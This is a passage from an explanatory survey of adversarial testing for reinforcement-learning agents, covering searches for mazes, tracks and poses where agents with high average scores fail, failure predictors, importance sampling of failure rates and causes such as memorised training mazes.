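A strict cut-off works badly for such mazes. In their two non-deterministic simulators, Biagiola and Tonella ran the agent ten times on each configuration and counted the configuration as a failure only if the agent failed more than half of the runs. Under this rule, a maze with a true failure rate of exactly 50% would count as a failure about 38% of the time. Reporting the estimated failure rate and the number of runs avoids this problem.

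Repeated runs also help distinguish mazes that are hard for the agent from mazes where it failed by chance. If an agent fails 1% of the time on every maze, a search that runs it once on each of 1,000 mazes will find about ten failures, even though those ten mazes are no harder for it than the rest. To check how reliable recorded failures are, Xu and colleagues ran the fully trained agent on configurations from training logs. The outcome changed for 2.0% of the parking configurations, 7.9% of the humanoid ones and 10.0% of the driving ones. In the parking task, 71 recorded failures became successes, more than half of all the failures in the log.

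Much of this is expected, because agents improve during training. But improvement can't explain why more successes became failures (291) than failures became successes (227) in the driving task. Chance differences between runs probably account for some of these changes, since the driving simulator doesn't behave identically every time.

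## Agents with human-level averages that fail on simple mazes

In 2018, Ruderman and colleagues at DeepMind searched for mazes that would defeat agents with human-level average scores. They presented the results in May 2019 at a safety workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The group included Charles Beattie, first author of the DeepMind Lab paper, and Hubert Soyer, a co-author of the IMPALA paper, so it had first-hand knowledge of the simulator and of agents of this type.

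Ruderman and colleagues used a standard task in which the agent sees a computer-generated 3D maze in first person. They asked whether the generator's mix of mazes has important biases, and whether these cause agents with high average scores to fail in certain mazes. To find out, they optimised the maze's structure to find layouts where the agent did badly, because more test mazes from the same generator would share the biases of the training mazes.

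### Building a bad maze step by step

Kohli and colleagues describe the method as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. Many optimisation methods calculate how a small change in each setting would alter the result, then move in the most promising direction. That doesn't work for a maze layout, because a wall is either there or not, so the search instead changes the maze, runs the agent and checks whether it does worse.

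According to Biagiola and Tonella, this was a local search that modified mazes from the generator, guided by the agent's performance. In outline, a local search of this type works as follows:

1. Take one or more mazes from the generator as starting candidates.
2. Run the agent on each candidate enough times to estimate its expected reward there.
3. Keep the candidates with the lowest estimates and discard the rest.
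4. Change some of the walls in the remaining mazes to make new candidates.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the agent fails badly enough or the time for the search runs out.

The agent's network stays fixed during the search, so the agent doesn't learn from the mazes it fails in and its weaknesses don't change.

Suppose the agent fails in 1 of 20 runs on the starting maze. The search makes fifty copies of the maze, each with a few walls changed, and the agent fails in 4 of 20 runs on one of them. The search then makes altered copies of that maze, and the agent fails in 9 of 20 runs on one of those. After enough rounds, the search may reach a maze where the agent almost never finds the goal.

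Some of these steps may be due to luck. If the changes made no difference and the agent still failed 5% of the time in each of the fifty copies, there would be a 55% chance of seeing at least four failures in 20 runs in at least one copy. Researchers can correct for this by running the agent again on the final maze and counting only the new runs.

A local search also needs some sign that it is getting closer to a maze where the agent fails. If the agent did equally well in every maze except a few where it failed completely, the search would have no guidance until it reached one of those few by chance. Partial failures provide guidance, and so does a reward that falls when the agent takes longer to reach the goal. The search's success therefore suggests that the agent's performance worsened gradually as the layout changed, at least along the sequences of mazes that the search followed.

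Running the agent on every candidate takes simulator time. Biagiola and Tonella say this would take prohibitively long in environments more complex than mazes, so their own method uses a failure predictor.

The search finds a bad maze, which may not be the worst one. If it ends at a maze y in the allowed set X, then

W(π) ≤ V(π, y),

because the minimum over the set cannot be higher than the score on any one member. The agent's true worst case is at least as bad as the one that the search found. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, since a better search might succeed. Kohli and colleagues give an example from image recognition, where many models appeared robust against weak attacks but had an accuracy of essentially 0% against stronger ones.

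### Mazes where failure is almost certain

DeepMind's post includes a histogram that groups maps by the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent fails on them. Most maps are at the low end, and a small fraction are near 1. Kohli and colleagues write that random sampling almost never produced maps with high failure probabilities, but that adversarial testing showed such maps exist.

A few unlucky runs can't explain a failure probability near 1. If the agent's true failure rate on a maze were 5%, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about one in ten trillion. No realistic search could try enough mazes to find such a streak by chance.

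DeepMind's agent failed mostly on particular layouts, much like the earlier example of an agent that always fails on one rare kind of maze. A user who needed one of those layouts could not fix the problem by letting the agent try again.

We can't tell from the histogram how common these layouts are. The search targeted them, so the number it found depends partly on how long it ran, and "almost never" doesn't specify a rate. Layouts that rare would barely change the average, so the near-certain failures are no reason to think the human-level average was miscalculated.

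### The same failures with fewer walls

Kohli and colleagues also simplified the mazes that the search had found, and report that the failure probability remained high even after they removed many walls. DeepMind's illustration shows the agent getting through a complex maze in a normal run but failing in a very simple one.

This step helps with the problem that a search for the lowest reward can end at a maze nobody can solve. Removing a wall can open routes, but it can't close any or make the shortest route to the goal longer. If the original maze was solvable within the time limit, every simplified version is too, and the best possible score for a player who knows the layout is at least as high. The agent's score stays low, so its regret remains high.

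Even if the original maze had been very long or unsolvable, the simplified one would be much easier to check. A reader can see from a plan with a handful of walls whether there is a way to the goal, which would be much harder with the dense mazes that a search might otherwise produce.

Similarly, programmers who find a file that crashes a program delete parts of it for as long as the crash still happens, because a shorter file is easier to diagnose. If removing a wall from a maze doesn't change the failure rate, that wall wasn't necessary for the failure. The remaining walls and the positions of the start and the goal are better places to look for the cause.

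The agents also kept failing after substantial changes to the maze, whereas many adversarial images depend on a precise pattern of small changes to the pixels. Each time the researchers removed a wall and the agent still failed, they had another failure case, so the failures cover a range of related layouts. This is more worrying than failure on a single maze, though these layouts could still be a tiny fraction of what the generator produces.

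Ruderman and colleagues describe the mazes as "surprisingly simple", and most people looking at the plan would agree. Simplicity is harder to judge from inside the maze. Fewer walls usually help a player without a map, who can see further and has fewer dead ends to search. But walls can also serve as landmarks, and a large open space that looks the same in every direction might be confusing. A direct comparison with humans would require people to play the same mazes in first person, with the same time limit and without seeing the plan first.

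Still, it would be surprising if people found these mazes difficult. The failures show that the complexity of a maze was an unreliable guide to whether these agents would solve it. We therefore can't assume that an agent able to handle complicated mazes can also handle simple ones. We assume this about people with good reason, because a person who can find their way through a complicated building rarely gets lost in a small one.

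### Failures shared by different agents

Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred between agents, including agents with significantly different architectures (the parts of a neural network and how they connect). To test for transfer, researchers search for a maze in which one agent fails, then run a second agent in it. The second agent played no part in the search, so if it fails there much more often than in ordinary mazes, the two agents share a weakness.

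Suppose the first agent fails in 95% of the mazes built against it, and the second agent fails in 60% of those mazes but only 2% of randomly generated ones. The transfer would be incomplete, but the second agent would still fail thirty times as often as usual. The comparison with randomly generated mazes is essential because an agent that fails in 60% of all mazes would have the same failure rate without any transfer.

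Testing whether a failure transfers to other agents in the same maze helps narrow down its possible causes. The table shows the result we would expect for each cause.

| Possible cause | Another agent of the same design | An agent with a different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| An accident of one training run | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| A weakness of the network design | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
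| A gap in the training mazes that all the agents share | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| A fault in the simulator | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| An unsolvable maze | Fails | Fails |

Transfer between architectures makes the first two causes unlikely as full explanations. It supports the suspicion that the bias comes from the training mazes, but the bias could also come from a training algorithm or reward that the agents share. Every agent would fail on an unsolvable maze, so transfer is weak evidence unless the maze has a solution, which is easier to verify in the simplified mazes.

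Dennis and colleagues' two-agent estimate of regret can miss failures that both agents share. Ruderman and colleagues' search could find them because it minimised a single agent's score. This is an advantage of targeting the raw score, as long as someone checks the results for mazes that are impossible or merely long.

The transfer result suggests that backing up one agent with another of a different architecture would provide less protection than their differences imply. If two agents each fail in one maze in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail in one maze in a million. If they fail in exactly the same mazes, both will fail in one maze in 1,000, the same rate as either agent alone.

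### Leaving the training distribution

The strongest reason for caution about the study is that its search could produce mazes unlike any in training. If those mazes were impossible under the training distribution, as Biagiola and Tonella say, random sampling from the training generator would never have found them. The histogram's contrast between random sampling and adversarial testing would then partly reflect the different mazes available to each method, so we couldn't use it to calculate how much faster the search finds failures among mazes the generator can produce.

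Just removing walls can take a maze out of the distribution. For example, the textbook depth-first generator never makes mazes with loops, and removing a single wall between two neighbouring cells in one of its mazes creates a loop.

Such failures still count against the broader claim that the agent has learned to navigate mazes, particularly when the maze is simple. Ruderman and colleagues were interested in this broader claim. They presented their search as a way to detect "directions in which agents may have failed to generalize", so it makes sense to look beyond the training mazes.

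Ruderman et al. and Kohli et al. both say that the agents matched human performance on average, so it would be wrong to call the result a failure of superhuman agents. The failures are still surprising because matching humans on average is a high standard. We would expect an agent with a poor average to fail in some simple mazes, and we would learn little from those failures about how far to trust a good average.

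The agents are also old. Later agents scored much higher in several kinds of DeepMind Lab maze, and some of them trained for far longer. They may have overcome these failures, but a higher average can't establish that. The failures transferred between agents from 2018, but they might not transfer to agents trained years later on other mazes. Researchers could test this by running the newer agents in the old mazes. They would also need to repeat the search against the newer agents, because an agent could solve all the old mazes and still fail in others.

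### Searches in other environments

Richard Everett, second author of the maze study, applied the same general idea to other tasks in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Everett, Cobb et al., 2019). He and his colleagues searched for layouts that gave agents the lowest or highest reward, and found some with rewards well below the usual average and others with rewards well above it. The average can therefore hide unusually easy tasks as well as unusually hard ones.

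One of the two environments in *Optimising Worlds* was a racing game. The agent earned reward in proportion to its speed along the track and lost 0.2 points per step, plus 300 points if it left the track, which also ended the episode. A longer manuscript of the paper shows a track with sharp corners that greatly reduced the agent's reward and a short track without them where it did very well. A human driver would probably have ranked the two tracks the same way. The search found a weakness, but not the odd reversal reported by Ruderman and colleagues, whose agents could solve complicated mazes but failed in simple ones.

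Biagiola and Tonella found some similar evidence in their driving task. They suspected that the agent might also fail on easier roads, so they dropped their usual requirement for a minimum number of curves and reran five versions of their search. All five found fewer failures than they had with the requirement; one, for example, found three instead of six. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the five, and the numbers are small, but there was no sign that the requirement had excluded many easy roads on which the agent fails.

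Adversarial search does not always lead to simple tasks. In driving and racing, the agents failed roughly where a person would look for failures, on difficult roads. In the mazes, they failed on simple layouts, which a tester who selected the most complicated ones by hand could have missed. A tester doesn't know in advance which of these situations applies to a new agent, which is a good reason to let the agent's own performance guide the search.

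*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) looks for weaknesses in two more recent navigation agents that search for a target in a house: DD-PPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and Uni-NaVid, which builds on a video and language model. The researchers compared the agents' success rates under different conditions and identified features of the task that made each agent less successful. They then used the most important feature to generate new environments.

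| Agent | Condition in which it did worse | Drop in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | The target is visible from few positions in its room | 28.5 |
| DD-PPO | In rooms of that kind, the target is not visible from a doorway | 22.5 |
| Uni-NaVid | The target stays out of sight for much of the shortest path | 37.3 |
| Uni-NaVid | The shortest path passes through many rooms | 34.8 |

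An overall success rate would hide these large differences. But they are differences between groups of tasks, so they don't show that either agent nearly always fails in any particular house. An agent in the same study reached a small room in a much larger house by changing direction when its path was blocked and moving on to unexplored areas. The difficult conditions, such as a target that is hard to see, would probably slow a person down too, so part of each drop may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a weakness specific to the agent.

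DD-PPO mainly had trouble with targets that were hard to see from within the room, whereas Uni-NaVid mainly had trouble with long routes on which the target was out of sight. This difference need not conflict with the transfer that Ruderman and colleagues found, because each agent may also have other weaknesses, and all four conditions make the target harder to see or further away. Running each agent in the houses that were hardest for the other would show how much their failures overlap.

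## How worst-case instances are searched for

The simplest way to look for failures is to keep drawing instances from the generator and running the agent on them. If the agent fails in a proportion p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If an agent fails on a fraction p of episodes, a test of 1/p randomly sampled episodes still has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p episodes. Conversely, finding no failures in n episodes shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

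Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/p rule, the company would need about 300 million accident-free miles to be reasonably sure the car is worth deploying.

Random testing can be too slow to find failures, even in a simulator. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stay standing, and the median robot fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing that robot fall at least once, a tester would need to run about 330,000 random episodes, more than the robot's entire training took.

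The local search used in the maze study doesn't solve this problem by itself, because it has no basis for choosing among the candidates when the agent almost never fails on any of them.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues got around the shortage of failures by using the agent's own training history. Earlier versions of an agent fail much more often than the finished one, and the training log already contains their episodes. The method works as follows:

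1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure added to the agent's actions.
2. Discard the earliest episodes, when the agent fails almost regardless of the instance.
3. Train a small network on the rest as a failure predictor.
4. Draw a pool of new instances from the generator and score each one with the predictor, which is much faster than running the agent.
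5. Run the finished agent on the instance with the highest score. If it succeeds, draw a new pool and try again.

They tested this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. For the humanoid, an instance is a starting pose, taken from another agent's successful runs so that the humanoid should be able to recover from it. For the car, an instance is a track shape described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall is a failure. They trained five agents for each task. The table gives the expected number of episodes to a first failure for the median agent, with the range in brackets.

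| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Highest-scoring instance in each pool | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Time for the median agent, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time for the median agent, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time, the method was still 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

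The pools contained 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses. With pools a tenth of that size, the median number of episodes rose to 23 and 173, so the method doesn't depend on a finely tuned pool size. If the predictor were perfect, it would be fastest to run the agent repeatedly on the single worst instance until it failed. Drawing a fresh pool each time is safer with an imperfect predictor, because one instance whose risk of failure is badly overestimated can't use up all the tests.

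The method assumes that the finished agent fails on the same sorts of instances as its earlier versions. Suppose the probability of failure is the instance's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. If an earlier version is 100 times weaker, its episodes contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn what makes an instance difficult. The predictor may then greatly overestimate the finished agent's failure rate, but this doesn't affect which tests are chosen, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

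A weakness that appears only late in training would violate this assumption. The assumption evidently held well enough in the two tasks Uesato and colleagues studied, but neither is a maze. The improvement could be much larger or smaller for an agent that has to explore and remember a layout.

### Recovering the true failure rate

A method that picks difficult instances makes the agent look much worse than it is on average. An agent that fails in 1 of 33 chosen episodes could still fail in only 1 of 110,000 episodes drawn at random from the generator. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each result less weight the more the method favoured its instance.

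Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces instance x, and q(x) the probability that the tester chooses it. Let c be 1 if the agent fails in an episode and 0 if it succeeds. The estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × c.

If the tester chose an instance 50 times as often as the generator would have produced it, a failure on that instance counts as only a fiftieth of a failure. On average, the estimated failure rate equals the true rate, as long as the tester has some chance of choosing every instance on which the agent can fail.

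Uesato and colleagues choose tests by drawing an instance x from the generator and accepting it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure. They run the agent only on accepted instances. The square root minimizes the variance of the estimate when the predictor is correct and failure is partly random. Accepting instances in proportion to f would undersample those on which the agent fails only occasionally, and the few failures seen there would carry very large weights.

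For example, suppose a maze generator produces an odd kind of maze 0.1% of the time. The agent fails half of its episodes in odd mazes and none in ordinary ones, so its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The predictor isn't very accurate. It gives odd mazes a failure probability of 0.25 and ordinary mazes 0.0001.

| | Odd mazes | Ordinary mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the generator's mazes | 0.1% | 99.9% |
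| True failure rate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted failure rate, f | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of acceptance, √f | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Share of the tests | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Weight of a failure | 0.021 | 1.05 |

The probability of accepting a maze is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01049. Odd mazes make up 0.0005 / 0.01049, or 4.8%, of the accepted mazes. The agent fails in half of the odd mazes, or 2.4% of all tests, so the first failure takes about 42 episodes on average instead of 2,000. The tester has to draw about 4,000 mazes to get 42 tests, but only the predictor has to process the rejected ones.

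Each failure is weighted by the overall probability of accepting a maze divided by the probability of accepting that particular maze. For an odd maze, the weight is 0.01049 / 0.5 = 0.021. Multiplying the 2.4% failure rate by this weight gives the true rate, 0.0005, even though the predictor was wrong about both kinds of maze. A run of 1,000 tests would produce about 24 failures, and the standard error would be roughly 20% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 48,000 episodes to produce that many failures.

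Always picking the highest-scoring maze from a pool of 1,000 would find a failure even sooner, after about three episodes. But the agent would then almost never run in low-scoring mazes, so the tests would provide little evidence of how often it fails there.

The gains were smaller for estimating failure rates than for finding a first failure, because estimating a rate requires testing every kind of instance that contributes to it. Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 under random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

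The estimate can be misleading if the predictor misses a kind of maze in which the agent often fails. Suppose another 0.1% of the mazes are of a second odd kind in which the agent also fails half the time, but the predictor rates them as ordinary. The true failure rate is now 0.001. In 62% of runs of 1,000 tests, the agent would not fail in any maze of the second kind, and the estimate would be near 0.0005, half the true rate. In most of the other runs, a single failure with a weight of 1.05 would raise the estimate to about 0.0015 or higher. The estimates would average to the true rate over many runs, but a tester usually does only one.

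Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure, which helps. They also designed the humanoid predictor to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. Finally, they suggest running random tests alongside the chosen ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

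They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had no failures by the end of the evaluation, so a tester could not have ranked those 36. Importance sampling picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, and the final version wasn't a particularly safe choice, so keeping it because it has the highest average score could mean discarding a more reliable one.

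### Changing an instance to make failure more likely

Drawing a pool and picking the best candidate works only if the pool contains a bad instance. If the odd mazes in the example were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. The tester could draw larger pools, but it may be quicker to build a suitable maze by altering an existing one.

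Indago, Biagiola and Tonella's tool, searches for configurations on which the agent is likely to fail, using a failure predictor instead of running the agent. It can start from a random configuration or from one on which the agent failed during training. It chooses what to change by calculating how much each setting raises or lowers the predicted probability of failure. In the parking task, for example, turning the car a little further away from its space might raise that probability more than any other small change. Indago makes the change if the result is still valid, then repeats the process for 5 seconds in the parking and humanoid tasks or 30 seconds in the driving task. The agent runs on the resulting configuration only after this search ends.

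Biagiola and Tonella tried hill climbing, which improves one configuration at a time, and a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of the best configurations in a population and also changes individual settings. The table gives the average number of failures per 100 configurations for the versions that started from training failures and used the predictor to choose changes. The second row is their version of Uesato and colleagues' method.

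| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring instance in a random pool | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The predictors behind these results were poor. On a held-out part of the training data, the parking predictor was correct 24% of the time when it predicted a failure, and it caught only 17% of the failures. Searching with these predictors still made failures much more common than in random testing. The predictors only have to indicate which changes are likely to increase the chance of failure, and a mistaken prediction wastes just one run of the agent.

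In the parking task, however, running the finished agent on the tasks it had failed during training produced 31 failures, more than either version of Indago. This method involves no search, so it can't discover a failure that didn't occur in training, and it stops working once the agent has learned to handle the old cases. Biagiola and Tonella created that situation by training agents on easier tasks. Replaying old failures then found one or two failures per 100 tests, while Indago found between 3 and 12.

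For this second experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained a version of the predictor on near misses, such as a parking attempt that took a long time to succeed or a car that almost left the road. Searches using this version found 12 failures in the humanoid task and 10 in the driving task, compared with 3 in each for a predictor trained only on success and failure. Even if an agent succeeded in every recorded episode, it may have struggled in some of them, and a search can use those episodes to look for failures.

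Biagiola and Tonella also continued training each agent on the configurations it had failed, to check that those configurations were solvable. The agents learned to complete the task in all of them. This is good evidence that the humanoid could recover from its starting poses, which the limits on its joint positions alone could not guarantee.

### Imagining the episode

Indago's predictor learns only from the starting configuration and the outcome. DreamTest, Xu and colleagues' tool, also learns from what happened in between. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop step by step, like the one Dreamer trains in.

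Given a new configuration, DreamTest predicts the agent's first action, the resulting state, the next action and so on until the imagined episode ends. At each step, it estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. It multiplies the two, adds up the products over all steps to get a failure score, and averages this score over several imagined episodes. The world model includes a learned imitation of the agent, so neither the simulator nor the agent has to run.

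Imagined episodes help most when failure depends on a long series of events. Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with a version that used the same learned information about the configuration but predicted the outcome directly, without imagining episodes. They scored how well each version ranked failures above successes, with 1 being perfect. In the driving task, DreamTest scored 0.393 and the direct version 0.177. In the humanoid task, the two scored almost the same, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls. Mazes may be more like the driving task, since getting lost depends on many decisions, but Xu and colleagues did not test mazes.

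Their first of two criticisms of earlier evaluations is that researchers judged predictors by the outcomes in the training log, which came from weaker versions of the agent. Their reruns showed that up to a tenth of those outcomes no longer applied to the finished agent, so a predictor could get credit for predicting failures that the agent had since overcome. Correcting the outcomes made little difference to the comparison, and DreamTest still had the best average score in all three tasks.

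The second criticism matters more for claims about finding failures. A search that starts from known failures can return them unchanged, and earlier evaluations counted these copies as successful finds. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm in the driving task, 50 tests produced an average of 36.8 failures, of which an average of 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the training log. The same problem may have inflated the count of 42 driving failures found by Indago's genetic algorithm. A similar combination in Xu and colleagues' experiments found only 0.4 new failures per 50 tests, though they used a different training log.

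A repeated failure shows that the agent has a weakness, because the finished agent fails again when it runs, but it doesn't show that the search can find new failures. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only new ones. The table shows the average number of new failures per 50 tests for the best combination of predictor and search in each task, using groups of ten predictors.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
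|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The differences are statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. DreamTest's results also depended heavily on the search method. In the driving task, it found 12.2 new failures by scoring a random pool and picking the top candidates, but only 3.8 with the genetic algorithm. Some of the simpler predictors found more than that with the same algorithm. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor can trap the search near a known failure, because a road that causes a crash usually causes the same crash after small changes.

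Training one DreamTest model took 20 minutes to an hour, compared with less than 10 minutes for an Indago-style predictor. Scoring a pool of 3,000 configurations then took about 30 seconds. Hill climbing in the driving task took 30 to 40 hours, mostly because the search kept producing invalid roads.

DreamTest's scores help a tester decide what to test first, but they aren't failure probabilities, because Xu and colleagues deliberately overrepresented failures when training the model. In principle, a tester could use the scores to accept or reject instances in importance sampling, where a wrong score makes the estimated failure rate less precise but doesn't bias it. Xu and colleagues did not use DreamTest to estimate failure rates.

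### Searching through designs

Settings such as a car's starting angle are easy to adjust gradually, but a maze layout is harder to describe in a few numbers. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett and his colleagues trained a network on many layouts from a hand-written generator. The network learned to encode each layout as a short list of numbers and to turn such a list back into a layout. A standard optimiser then searched over these lists, using the agent's reward in each resulting layout to choose the next list to try.

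In the racing game, the search found one track on which the agent consistently crashed and earned a reward of 0.13, and another on which it earned 0.99. In a second game, four agents harvested resources that grew back faster when other resources were nearby. Their average reward was 0.61. The search lowered it to 0.05 by spreading the resources out and raised it to 0.92 by grouping them and removing walls.

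The search minimised reward, not regret, so part of the drop to 0.05 may come from the layouts and not from the agents' mistakes. Resources that are far apart grow back more slowly, so even ideal harvesters would collect less. A maze version would also need a separate check that the goal can be reached, because a network that produces realistic-looking layouts may still close off the only route to it.

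A network can also learn to design mazes directly. In *Learning to Design Games*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a network that starts with an empty grid and places one wall at a time. It cannot place a wall that would cut off the goal, so every maze has a route. Its reward increases with the number of steps the agent takes from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and it learns through the same kind of trial and error as a navigation agent.

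Zhang and colleagues trained designers against four agents in grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 cells. The best mazes were very different for each:

| Agent | Mazes that delayed it most |
|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest route | One long, narrow path without forks |
| Explores each branch to its end, then backtracks | Large open areas with a single entrance |
| Keeps a wall on its right | Highly symmetrical mazes with zigzag walls |
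| Learns by reinforcement learning, with limited training | Many forks |

The first of these mazes reveals no weakness, since the agent takes many steps only because the shortest route is long, and its regret is zero. The open areas are more interesting because they delay the agent by exploiting how it searches. It enters an area and visits every cell twice, although a player with a better view might see at once that it is empty. A tester who assumed that more walls always make a maze harder would not have thought of this design.

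The result for the learning agent is limited because Zhang and colleagues kept retraining it as the mazes changed, so the mazes with many forks did not come from a search against one finished policy. The agent also saw a map of the whole maze, unlike the agents in DeepMind Lab. The experiments with fixed-rule agents are closer to a test of a finished policy, and they show that a designer can discover an agent's particular habits using only how long the agent takes. Other researchers have used learned designers to produce training mazes.

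### Looking for different failures

Once a search finds one maze that an agent fails, it can easily produce a hundred more by moving a wall that doesn't affect the failure. A few failures with different causes are better for understanding the agent. Biagiola and Tonella therefore grouped failures by the path the agent took and measured how evenly they were spread across the groups, from 0% if all were in one group to 100% if every group had the same number. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures, which scored 13%, while hill climbing found 11, which scored 87%. The 11 are probably more useful for diagnosing the agent's weaknesses.

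The number of groups is somewhat arbitrary, and a different number can change which search looks best. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40. They needed this check because their definition of a new failure includes any configuration that differs from a known failure in the fourth decimal place.

These methods measure variety after the search has finished, but a search can also aim for variety from the start. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses a method called MADRID to look for weaknesses in a trained agent that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is and stores the worst situation found so far for each area. It repeatedly takes a stored situation, changes it slightly and estimates the agent's regret by comparing the agent with another policy. The new situation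 replaces the one stored for its area if its regret is higher.

Because the search compares situations only with others in the same area, one severe weakness near the goal can't displace smaller ones in midfield. A search over mazes could group them by number of walls and length of the shortest route instead. It would then report the worst maze it found with five walls as well as the worst with fifty, which would make simple failures like those in the maze study hard to miss. But the search can guarantee variety only in the features someone has chosen. If an agent's failures depend on whether the goal is in a corner, an archive sorted by number of walls might contain the same weakness many times.

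### What the searches can establish

The table summarises the methods. "Running the agent" includes the simulator, which is usually the slowest part.

| Method | Requirements | Main cost | What a result can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A generator | About 3/p episodes to rule out a failure rate of p | An upper limit on the failure rate for that generator |
| Local search that runs the agent | A score that worsens gradually | Running the agent on every candidate | Failures exist, possibly outside the generator's range |
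| Picking from a pool with a predictor | A generator and a training log with failures | Training the predictor, then a few runs of the agent | Failures exist among the generator's instances |
| Importance sampling | The same, with known probabilities of acceptance | Hundreds or thousands of runs | An estimate of the failure rate |
| Indago | A training log and a way to make valid changes | Seconds of search for each run | Failures exist, including some that are too rare for a pool |
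| DreamTest | A log of every step in training | Up to an hour of training for each model | The same, often with more new failures per run |
| Search among encoded layouts | Many example layouts | Running the agent on every candidate | Layouts with unusually low or high scores exist |
| Learned maze designer | A way to build mazes piece by piece | Training the designer, with many runs of the agent | Which designs delay a particular agent |
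| Archive of varied failures | Chosen features and a policy for comparison | Running both policies on many candidates | Weaknesses exist in different parts of the range |

Most of these methods can show that an agent has a weakness but can't show that it has none. After 3,000 random episodes without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate on the generator's instances is below about 1 in 1,000. A search for the worst instances that finds no failures gives no such limit, because the tester usually doesn't know how likely the search was to try the instances on which the agent fails. Importance sampling can provide a limit, but only if every failing instance has a large enough chance of acceptance.

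An agent can still have failures when a search finds none. Uesato and colleagues retested their five humanoid agents on the poses that had made them fall in training. One agent succeeded on all of them, but random testing showed that it still fell from other poses. In Xu and colleagues' parking task, a genetic algorithm guided by one of the simpler predictors found no new failures in any of its ten runs of 50 tests. With DreamTest and hill climbing, 50 tests of the same agent found 14.5 on average.

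Trying every instance would find the worst one, but this is possible only in tiny mazes. A 5 by 5 grid with a fixed start and goal, where every other cell is either open or blocked, has about 8.4 million possible layouts, many of them unsolvable. An 8 by 8 grid has more than 4 quintillion.

A more practical way to judge a search is to try it on a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with a related method in a 5 by 5 maze where cells block the agent with some probability instead of always. The designer distributes a fixed total of blocking probability, and the most effective choice is to put half in each of the two cells next to the start, or half in each of the two cells next to the goal. The method found one of these two solutions. A tester could similarly add a weakness to a trained navigation agent, such as stopping whenever it enters a certain kind of room, and count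 how often the search finds it. If the search rarely finds the added weakness, its failure to find one in the original agent is little evidence that none exists.

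## Why agents with high averages fail

An agent that solves nearly every random maze but fails in a simple constructed one hasn't learned to navigate mazes in general. There are four main explanations for the failure. The agent may have memorised its training mazes. It may reach goals without building or using a map. It may have learned a search strategy that works in typical randomly generated mazes but fails in others. Or it may navigate well, but towards something that coincided with the goal only during training. Each explanation has some experimental support, though mostly from agents much simpler than those in DeepMind's maze study.

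### Memorised mazes

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) measured how many mazes an agent can memorise. The agents moved around a grid, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. In some training mazes, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of one half and kept the result whenever that maze came up again. An object's type then no longer indicated whether its reward was positive or negative, so an agent could score well only by remembering each object's reward in each maze.

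The highest possible score in every maze was 2.1, and an agent lost 1 point if it ran out of time. The table shows average scores in the easiest type of maze for the three best agents with a convolutional network, a common design for processing images. All the test mazes had ordinary rewards.

| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
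|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
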